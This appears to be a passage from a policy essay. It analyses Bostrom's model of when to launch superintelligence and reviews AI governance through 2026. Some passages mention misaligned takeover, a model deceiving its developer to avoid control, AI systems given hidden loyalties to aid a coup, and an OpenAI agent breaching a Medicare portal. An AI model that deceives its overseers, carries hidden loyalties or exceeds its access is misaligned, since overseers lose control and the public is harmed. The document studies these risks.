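In the simplest model, people must launch superintelligence either today or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives an average of roughly 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, each person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 percent.

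Bostrom's threshold rises to 98.6 percent if each year after the launch is also twice as good as a year now. It falls to 33 percent if superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people could expect to live another 60 years instead of 40. The 97 percent figure therefore depends heavily on the assumptions that superintelligence would stop ageing and that everyone would get the treatment.

The LessWrong reader who compared this gamble to killing 97 percent of humanity for certain, so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, also argued that the gamble is worse. The surviving 3 percent could have children, whereas a failed launch would end humanity. The reader concluded that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble worse than a massacre that would horrify almost everyone. Bostrom replied that a rise in life expectancy doesn't make a risk acceptable.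 He added that choosing the victims by lottery would give people equal chances but radically unequal outcomes, and that some people object to unequal outcomes in themselves.

That difference is real, but it is an uncomfortable defence of the gamble because it suggests that everyone dying is in some way better than a few people surviving. It also counts against risking power concentration, since a coup would produce extremely unequal outcomes.

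### Choosing a launch date

Usually the choice is about when to launch. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's second model balances the two with four quantities:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1400.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
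- g is the fraction by which safety work reduces that chance each year.

If p₀ is 50 percent and g is 10 percent, the risk falls to 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two. To treat this as a smooth decline, he converts g into a continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g). The risk after t years is then p₀e^(−rt), and a person alive today can expect this many more years of life:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

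The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. At the best date, a slightly longer wait makes no difference, so the derivative of E(t) is zero. Taking the derivative and cancelling common factors gives:

p₀e^(−rt) × (m₀ + r) = m₀ − m₁

Solving for t gives the best waiting time:

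t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

In plain terms, another year of waiting reduces the risk of disaster by roughly r times its current level. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, and those deaths count against waiting to the extent that these people would have survived the launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk is larger than this loss. (The term m₁ is a small correction for the year of ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait.)

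Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Then r is about 0.105, the expression in brackets is about 2.68, and the best wait is 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, and about a fifth of the people alive at the start have died. Average life expectancy at the start is about 910 years with this wait, compared with 700 with an immediate launch.

If the initial risk is 20 percent instead, and still falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is only about eight months, because the risk is already close to the level at which waiting longer isn't worthwhile.

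Now suppose the risk is 50 percent but falls by only 1 percent of its value each year. The first year of waiting reduces it by half a percentage point, which raises the average person's chance of survival by 0.5 points. But 2.5 percent of people die in that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, which lowers the average chance by about 1.25 points. The next year is no better. Because the risk falls so slowly, the best choice is to launch at once, even at a 50 percent risk of killing everyone.

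Very fast progress on safety also leads to an early launch, because researchers soon finish the work. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 90 percent a year, the best wait is 1.7 years. The longest waits come when progress is slow but still worth waiting for. If the risk is 99 percent and nobody can reduce it, the best choice in Bostrom's model is never to launch.

The calculated best date is precise, but missing it by a few years changes life expectancy little. With an initial risk of 20 percent, falling by 10 percent a year, waiting the recommended eight months adds less than one year to a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. Compared with that date, waiting three years would shorten each person's expected life by about eight years and cut the risk of extinction from nearly 19 percent to under 15. Someone with even a modest extra reason for caution could therefore wait several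 years and lose little expected life.

The death rate is a larger problem. At 2.5 percent a year, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die annually. Bostrom's own count is about 62 million, or less than 0.8 percent. The average person does have about 40 years left, but the formula holds the death rate constant, while the actual rate among people alive today starts low and rises as they age. This makes the first years of a delay look about three times as deadly as they would be.

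Correcting this changes the answers considerably. When a 50 percent risk falls by 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting loses about 0.4 percentage points instead of 1.25. The risk falls by half a point in that year, which outweighs the loss, so an immediate launch is no longer best. When the same risk falls by 10 percent a year, a constant death rate of just under 0.8 percent would lengthen the best wait from 9.4 years to about 20. The true figure lies between the two, because today's population would age during the wait and its death rate would rise.

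### Discounting and risk aversion

The calculations so far give a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3 percent, which gives each year of life 3 percent less weight for every year that someone has to wait for it. At that rate, a life of 1,400 more years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an ordinary remaining life about 18. A successful launch then makes life less than twice as valuable, instead of 35 times, and the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

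The table gives the best waiting time in several versions of Bostrom's model:

| Version of the model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
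| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting by itself delays the launch, but if life afterwards is much better, impatient people want it sooner. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, and life twice as good after the launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

With the same rate of progress and a 3 percent discount rate, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching while the risk was above about 34 percent. This is because the better the future would be, the more it is worth waiting to improve the chance of reaching it.

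The other adjustment is for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, even though the expected number of years is the same. Bostrom represents this caution with a standard formula from economics, in which the value of x years is x^(1−γ)/(1−γ) and a higher γ means more risk aversion. He takes γ = 0.26 from research in health economics, where estimates run from about 0.15 to 0.35.

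At γ = 0.26 a person turns down the coin flip for a doubled life but accepts it for a life 2.6 times as long. That person is still rather bold, and without discounting, this γ lowers the threshold only from 97 percent to 93. Häggström suspects the average person would refuse even a 1 percent risk of death in order to live to 1,000. For someone with 40 years left, that refusal would require a γ above 0.99. Either Häggström is wrong about the average person, or the formula leaves out most of what people fear about the end of the world because it is fitted to choices about a person's own lifespan. The second is at least as likely, since the end of the world would also kill their children.

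### A pause once AGI exists

Bostrom divides the future into phases because safety work would probably advance at different rates over time. Before AGI exists, researchers reduce the risk by 5 or 10 percent a year. Once they can study the finished system, the rate rises to 70 percent a year for 0.3 years. It then drops to 25 percent for a year, to 5 or 10 percent for the next five years, and to 2 percent after that.

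If AGI is five years away, the risk is 50 percent today, and early progress is 5 percent a year, the best pause between building AGI and deploying it is 1.3 years. With an initial risk of 20 percent, the best pause is about nine months, and with 1 percent, there should be no pause.

Most of the pauses in Bostrom's results last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points where one assumed phase ends and the next begins. The recommended pause therefore largely reflects how long he assumes rapid progress will last. This has not been measured, since there has been no AGI to study.

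If people could also bring AGI forward, doing so would often be better under the same model. In the example with a 50 percent risk, the best plan is to build AGI immediately instead of in five years, then pause for 1.3 years. Rushing is worthwhile only because of the pause that follows. But leading companies today are only a few months ahead of their rivals, so a company that rushed ahead on this reasoning might be unable to pause that long without being overtaken.

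The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate in the meantime. If AGI already existed and carried a 20 percent risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years. It would shrink to under seven months if bioweapons, drones or war doubled the death rate. If medicine instead cut the death rate to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause at a 50 percent risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent.

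### Deciding by test results

A fixed pause assumes that people know how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, they know only that the risk when AGI arrives is one of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, all equally likely. They run a test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 30 percent of the time.

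Such a test can separate very dangerous systems from fairly safe ones. If a system is equally likely to carry a 5 percent or an 80 percent risk, a single pass raises the probability that it is the safer one to 83 percent. If the two possible risks are 10 and 20 percent, a pass raises that probability only to 53 percent.

With tests, people can choose a rule instead of a fixed launch date, launching early if the results are good and continuing to work if they are bad. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20 percent to 17. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Testing has a net benefit in all eight scenarios, but never more than 4 percent, partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and rather weak.

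The same approach suits institutional readiness. For instance, a government could tie a launch to the results of audits for hidden loyalties. Bostrom warns that tests are valuable only if decision-makers let the results change what they do. This is a serious obstacle when the test is meant to limit the power of the person who would have to accept a bad result.

### Priority to the worst off

The best waiting time varies widely between people. For a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with five years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. The cutoff for wanting an immediate launch is a little over nine remaining years. Healthy young people should be willing to wait even longer, because their risk of death stays very low for decades.

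Prioritarians give the same benefit more weight if it goes to someone who is badly off, rather than simply adding up everyone's gains and losses. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the people who gain most from speed tend to be badly off. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because their lower life expectancy outweighs their younger average age.

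The effect of giving priority to the badly off depends on who counts as badly off. Measuring by remaining years gives extra weight to old people and favours an earlier launch, while measuring by years already lived gives extra weight to the young and favours a later one. Bostrom rejects years already lived as the measure, using an example in which two people aged 10 and 20 have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to the medicine merely because they have lived fewer years.

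He prefers to count the total length of a life. By that measure, people around 80 in rich countries are the worst off, since children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most children will. This again favours an earlier launch, though he is unsure what the measure implies for poor countries, where many infants die. On the "full cup" view, living far beyond 70 has little value, so the best launch date would be significantly later.

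Bostrom doesn't calculate how many years giving priority to the worst off would cut from the wait. His argument also covers only people who are badly off before the launch. If the launch leads to a brutal dictatorship, its victims will be among the worst off people who have ever lived, so a prioritarian must give them extra weight too. Poor people are unlikely to be safe from such a regime. Priority to the worst off therefore favours speed when the main danger is a quick death for everyone, but could favour delay when the main danger is oppression.

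### When the danger is rule by a few

The same formula can give a rough answer for power concentration, though this adaptation is an illustration and does not come from Bostrom's paper. Suppose a failed launch puts a small group in permanent control but kills nobody, and the group shares the medicine, so everyone can expect 1,400 more years of life. Let s be the quality of a year under the group's rule, on a scale where death is 0 and a year today or after a good launch is 1. A negative s means a life worse than death.

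If captured rule has probability p, the launch gives each person the equivalent of 1,400 × (1 − p + ps) = 1,400 × [1 − p(1 − s)] good years. This is the earlier expression with p(1 − s) in place of p, so the same formula gives the best waiting time, with p₀(1 − s) in place of p₀. The yearly improvement, g, now measures how quickly laws, courts and other institutions reduce the chance of captured rule.

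The table gives the results when that chance starts at 50 percent:

| Quality of life under captured rule | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as good as today (s = 0.5) | Launch now | 2.8 years | 2.9 years |
| No better than death (s = 0) | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| As bad as life today is good (s = −1) | 36.5 years | 15.9 years | 4.9 years |

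People disagree widely about s. The LessWrong reader who preferred a luxurious, brainwashed world to the present one would set it above 1, in which case captured rule is no reason to wait. Someone who agrees with Pettit that unchecked power takes away people's freedom even under a kind ruler would set it lower. With improvement of 10 percent a year, launching immediately is best once s is above about 0.63.

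Length of life can outweigh every other factor in this calculation. Suppose a launch were certain to produce captured rule, and the only alternative were never to launch. The calculation would still favor launching if a year under the rulers were worth more than 3 percent of a year today, because people would have 35 times as many years to live. Many people would refuse that bargain. They may value self-government in a way that doesn't add up year by year, or they may be thinking of descendants who would live under the same rulers.

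If the rulers keep the medicine for themselves and everyone else lives an ordinary 40 years at today's quality, captured rule is nearly as bad as death in this model, since both deprive people of the extra centuries. The best wait then changes to about 9.1 years at 10 percent improvement, close to the 9.4 years for extinction.

A real launch could fail in both ways, and the two risks may fall at very different speeds. A pause long enough for engineers to make AI safer may therefore do little to stop someone from capturing power. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI kills everyone, which engineers halve each year, and a 30 percent chance that someone captures power and rules in a way no better than death, which institutions reduce by only a hundredth each year. The best wait is then a little over three years. By that time the chance of extinction is about 2 percent, but the chance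 of captured power is still 29 percent. Waiting longer for such slow institutions would lose more lives than it saved.

The result depends heavily on g, the yearly rate at which the risk falls, and nobody has estimated it well for institutions. It could even be negative if companies gain political influence faster than regulators gain skill, in which case waiting would make things worse. One of Bostrom's readers worried that a society repeating his calculation every year would always get the same answer and never launch. That won't happen if the risk falls. After one year of 10 percent progress, a wait of 9.4 years becomes 8.4. But if a legislature makes no progress that year, the formula will again give 9.4 years, and it will keep doing so until people recognize that their estimate of g was too high.

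Institutions also tend to improve in jumps, when a law passes or a court rules. Suppose a law could pass in three years and would cut the chance of captured rule from 50 percent to 20, and nothing else would change that chance. If captured rule is no better than death, waiting is worthwhile if the law has at least a 12 percent chance of passing. If captured rule is half as good as life today, the law needs about a 37 percent chance. A government may find it easier to judge a particular bill's prospects than to judge how much institutions in general improve each year.

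### The price of one year

A participant in an online debate about pausing AI made a rougher estimate, which doesn't try to find the best date, of how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of misaligned takeover to be worth it for people alive today. The participant put that risk at 30 percent and counted a takeover as equivalent to 60 percent of people dying, because it might kill about half of humanity on average and might leave some survivors worse off than now. The expected loss is then equivalent to 18 percent of humanity dying. If a year's delay does harm equivalent to 0.5 percent dying, it is worthwhile when it removes about one fortieth of the takeover risk, cutting it from 30 percent to about 29.25 percent.

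The participant expected a well-timed two-year pause to achieve far more, perhaps removing a third or a half of the risk. Without a pause, researchers might have only a few months with AI that could do safety research, and companies might spend about 7 percent of their effort on that research. If companies raised that share to 70 percent during a two-year pause, they would put ten times the effort into safety research for about ten times as long.

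A yearly loss from delay of 0.5 percent is much closer to the real death rate, which is just under 0.8 percent, than Bostrom's 2.5 percent is. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would have to remove about a seventh of the takeover risk at Bostrom's rate, but only about one part in 24 at the real rate.

The estimate was a reply to a sceptic who put the chance of extinction from AI at 4 percent. With that risk, and the same harm from delay, a year's pause would have to remove an eighth of the danger to be worthwhile. The sceptic doubted that it could, because safety research depends on feedback from building and using AI. The two sides largely agree on the arithmetic and disagree mainly about how large the danger is and how quickly research could reduce it.

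The same method can be applied to power concentration. A 10 percent chance that a small group seizes power and quality of life falls to half of today's level is an expected loss of 5 percent. If each year of delay causes a loss of 0.5 percent, the delay would have to remove a tenth of the risk annually to break even, for example by cutting it from 10 percent to 9 percent in the first year.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, considers how long to keep running AI rather than when to start. In Bostrom's summary, a planner uses AI to speed up economic growth but accepts a constant risk of extinction each year it runs. The best stopping time depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If AI doubled incomes every seven years and carried a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, each doubling would carry a risk of about 7 percent. A planner might continue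 for decades if they valued each doubling as much as the last, but would soon stop if they valued each one half as much as the one before.

Jones finds that if AI also lowers death rates, the planner should tolerate a much higher total risk, because people who are already rich still want to live longer. This supports Bostrom's view that medicine is the best reason to take the risk, and weakens any case for speed based on economic growth alone.

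Jones's assumption that the risk recurs every year also fits power concentration better than the assumption that it all falls on a single launch date. Commanders of an army that runs on AI could attempt a coup in any year, including long after the first successful launch. Waiting for a safe launch would do little to prevent a later coup unless the safeguards stayed in place.

### Counting future generations

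All these calculations change if people who don't yet exist also count. Bostrom took this impersonal view in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if a surviving civilisation could use them for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose only 1 percent of that future.

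This doesn't mean humanity should wait millions of years, because other disasters could strike first. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the risk of those disasters with the risk of launching AI. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would improve humanity's odds only as much as a year of other threats would worsen them. Suppose other threats have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, and the risk from AI starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The best wait is then about 38 years, four times as long as for people who count only themselves, and the risk from AI at launch is under 1 percent.

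Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks. Spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce existential risk, because someone who had held back might launch once the risk fell to a level they accepted.

The impersonal view matters even to people who adopt it only partly. One LessWrong reader reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy was still about 1,008 years. In every case the reader tried, the launch moved back by at least four years. The method is crude because it fixes the sacrifice first and then calculates how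 long a delay that sacrifice allows. It therefore adds delay even in the cases with no safety progress, where the extra wait achieves nothing.

Economic growth complicates the impersonal case for delay. According to Bostrom, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper that humanity may be in a period when it can make technologies that could destroy it but cannot yet afford much protection. Faster growth could shorten that period and improve the chance of long-run survival, even if it raised the danger for a while.

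Another reader of Bostrom's post rejected the impersonal calculation. If more than 10²³ people might one day live, the eight billion alive today count for almost nothing in it, and the reader found any morality with that result "ghastly". This objection has force against giving future people full weight, but much less against giving them some weight, as in the rerun with a 10 percent sacrifice. The reader favours faster development but admitted that the case for it depends largely on the risk being low.

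Another objection is that delay is not the safe default, even granting that the long-term future matters. Nobody knows whether advanced AI would have worse values than humans or better ones, and if they would be better, delay would risk entrenching the worse ones. If the evidence is equally thin on both sides, speed is as reasonable a default as delay. A slight tilt in the evidence, such as 51 percent against 49, should not decide policy either, because policy would then reverse with every new argument. It would be better to judge by effects that people can analyse with some confidence, such as getting new medicines sooner to people alive now.

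The weakness of this challenge is that a delay is usually easier to undo than a launch. A society that waits a year can usually still launch, and may have learned something about what values the AI would have, whereas a launch that goes wrong may be irreversible. A delay can also become hard to reverse, as Bostrom fears could happen with a moratorium, but a deadline would reduce that danger.

The challenge is even weaker when the danger comes from people. Nobody has observed how a superintelligence would treat humanity, but there is a long record of how rulers treat people who cannot remove them. That record, which includes Leopold II's rule in the Congo, gives no reason to think a lasting dictatorship is as likely to improve the world as to harm it.

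## Whether institutions improve when they are given time

The case for waiting until institutions are ready assumes that somebody will use the time to improve them. The waiting formula expresses this assumption as the yearly rate at which the risk falls, which nobody has measured for laws and courts. The best available evidence comes from how people handled earlier dangerous technologies and what governments and AI companies have done since 2023.

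Readiness as a whole is too broad to measure. The framework in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* compares the capabilities of AI with society's capacity to control them, but neither has an agreed scale. Its parts are easier to check:

- whether outsiders can test a company's strongest models, including those that only its staff use
- whether companies promptly report serious incidents
- whether independent auditors can see what they need to see
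- whether the law limits what a government may do with AI
- whether courts and legislatures can enforce these rules against a company or a president who refuses to comply

### Three earlier technologies

| Technology | Who waited, and for how long | What people built | Rules before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, about seven months for most of the work | Safety levels for laboratories, conditions on research grants | Before any known harm |
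| Nuclear weapons | Nobody | An inspection agency (1957), a treaty against their spread (1970) | After two bombings and an arms race |
| Aviation in the United States | Nobody | Licences (1926), a national safety agency (1958) | Mostly after crashes |

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. Other researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American research, made similar precautions a condition of its grants in 1976. It relaxed them within a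 few years, as experience suggested the dangers were smaller than feared.

This pause was unusually easy to organise. It covered a short list of experiments, a conference at Asilomar was due to review it, and a single agency could enforce the result by withholding funding. Hardly anyone was earning money from the technology yet. None of this is true of advanced AI. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the conference prepared laboratories for accidents but did nothing about governments that intended harm. At around the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret biological weapons programme, although it had recently signed a treaty banning such weapons.

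In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Neither side would take the first risk, and the United States tested two more bombs that July. The plan had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

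By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, five countries had tested nuclear weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, the treaty's inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were checking the sites it had declared. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. AI auditors would be misled in the same way if they saw only released models while a company kept a stronger one for itself.

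Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, as the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). The controls were enforceable partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such scarce ingredient, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. The closest equivalent is computing power, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips. That gives governments some control for now, though less than uranium did, because anyone can copy a finished model.

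In aviation, people learned from disasters. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people. Flying eventually became very safe. But each crash killed a limited number of people, left wreckage to study and left Congress able to pass a law afterwards, whereas a successful coup might well prevent Congress from doing so.

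Good regulators can also deteriorate. The US Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX before two of the airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Only the biologists waited, so these cases can't show how often waiting succeeds. But Asilomar shows that people can write useful rules within two years if they agree on the danger and know which questions to answer.

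### Emergency powers

A government that wants to halt AI development quickly may be tempted to declare an emergency, because ordinary legislation is slow. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if four in every hundred democracies would otherwise begin to decline in a given year, seven would under a state of emergency.

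The size of the effect is uncertain. The first version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), estimated it at 59 percent for the same number of countries over the same years. The association also does not prove that emergency powers cause the decline. A war or an economic crisis can damage a democracy by itself, and leaders who already want more power have a reason to declare emergencies. A state of emergency may therefore be a symptom of democratic decline as well as a cause. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, examines emergency powers as one of three ways terrorism might weaken democracy. It tentatively concludes that the growth of a repressive state and the rise of populist politics matter more.

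This evidence is more relevant to how a government should delay AI than to whether it should. Fast development carries the same danger, because an AI disaster would also be a reason to declare an emergency. During the coronavirus pandemic, V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that measures democracy, counted extra executive powers with no end date and no oversight as a violation of democratic standards. A law that lets officials halt AI development should at least include an end date and oversight.

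### AI rules since 2023

American institutions have improved since 2023 without a pause in AI development, but slowly. California's governor signed the state's law on the most advanced AI models 30 months after the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause, which would have ended about two years before the signing. The first independent audits required by any state's law will not begin until 2028.

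The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

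The law mainly requires disclosure. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, it sets no particular standards and only requires developers to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But incident reports and the summaries about internal models are exempt from public records requests. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company that could face it. The computing threshold may also become outdated as developers learn to train capable models with fewer operations, so a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027.

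New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline and also requires yearly audits of the largest developers, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. Auditors may read unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid them to take copies or notes.

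The Illinois law's sponsor wants safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (quoted in Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). But if the AI Futures Project is right, AI will already have overtaken the best human researchers by the time the law's audits begin. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins warn that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

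The federal government moved faster by acting without Congress. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review in which officials can examine new models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. OpenAI also limited the release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, disputes how voluntary the review is and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims one. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose how the arrangement works.

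Early government access to models could reveal dangers that a company missed or hid. But if the public can't see the standard officials use, it can't check whether they stopped a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

Voluntary promises by companies have proved easy to withdraw. Anthropic had promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web noted that November in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The California law allows this if the company publishes the new policy and a justification within 30 days.

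Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a fixed list of safety requirements can lead a company to spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. This is a reason to keep company rules flexible, but flexibility also lets a company drop rules because they are inconvenient.

Incident reporting failed in Australia, where the government didn't learn until September that in June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported the delay in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". California's law might not have alerted Australia any sooner. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury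 or damage on a catastrophic scale, and an agent that breaks into a database may cause none of these. Companies also report to a state office, which has no duty to warn foreign governments.

### Which rules could stop a seizure of power

The state laws mainly address accidents and misuse by criminals or terrorists. California law treats a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The AI model must also have helped someone make a weapon such as a bioweapon, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control. An AI-enabled coup might not meet this definition, because the systems could obey the person directing them and kill nobody.

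All three state laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and California's does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A president could therefore buy an army of personally loyal machines without breaking any of these laws, as long as the purchase was otherwise lawful.

A plot by a company's chief executive could also escape these laws. If a model deceives its developer to avoid control, California may treat this as an incident. But a model given a hidden loyalty on the chief executive's orders would deceive everyone except the person in charge. The law's special whistleblower protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can still report lawbreaking under general California law, but an engineer who noticed the plot might struggle to identify a law it broke.

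Some provisions written for other dangers would also help against a coup. The summaries about internal models give officials some warning of what a company hasn't released. California also requires large developers to give their safety staff an anonymous way to complain, and the company doesn't have to show a complaint to an executive or director accused in it. In Illinois, auditors must assess whether the people responsible for safety have real authority, but they don't have to search for hidden loyalties, so a company could pass with one in place.

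Amodei proposes stronger rules, modelled on aviation regulation. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of any model that failed. He would limit this power to those four dangers so that officials can't use it for political ends. This is sensible, but it means the tests would not cover power concentration.

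His separate proposals on civil liberties would restrain a president more than any of the state laws, but Congress has not enacted them. A court or legal panel might control an off switch for autonomous weapons, and the government could not use fully autonomous weapons inside the country. Agencies could no longer get around privacy law by buying bulk data about Americans from private companies. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have access to AI as capable as the government's.

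Amodei proposes weaker safeguards against AI executives like himself. He says that AI companies need more separation of powers than ordinary firms and points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. A body that a company created for itself is a weaker check than a court or regulator, which the company can't reorganise.

### Learning from real systems

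Waiting may achieve little if institutions learn mainly from experience with real systems. Amodei argues that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important dangers because nobody yet knew what form those dangers would take. He thinks policymakers became more willing to act in 2026 after seeing what newer models could do, especially Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that revealed serious cybersecurity risks. An earlier pause would have delayed that evidence. Amodei runs a company that profits from releasing models, but the timing of recent policy fits his account.

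Kapoor and Narayanan give a similar example from the early internet. When worms spread through networks and caused billions of dollars in damage, defenders responded with better browsers, quicker repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Freely available automated tools that found flaws on a superhuman scale ended up helping defenders. The transition was still painful, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites.

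People learned from the computer worms because they could see the damage and repair it. If an AI's hidden loyalty was discovered only during a coup, the people who could have learned from it might no longer be in charge. Institutions would therefore have to practise on loyalties deliberately planted in AI systems for that purpose.

The value of exposure to AI systems is a strong argument against halting development before there is anything useful to study. It is a weaker argument against a pause now, because regulators could spend years examining existing models without exhausting what they could learn. More powerful systems will bring surprises, but an inspector who has never examined current models is unlikely to do better with more powerful ones.

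### Whether slow adoption gives institutions enough time

Institutions may be able to adapt without any delay because people adopt new technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor take this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from the adoption of those products across the economy. Since the later steps take time, they expect the largest effects to unfold over decades. Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so governments and organisations have many chances to intervene. They therefore worry less about how quickly the models improve.

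They recommend building resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For instance, governments can guard against AI-designed bioweapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, without restricting any model. Forethought's advice to buy military AI from several suppliers applies the same idea to coups.

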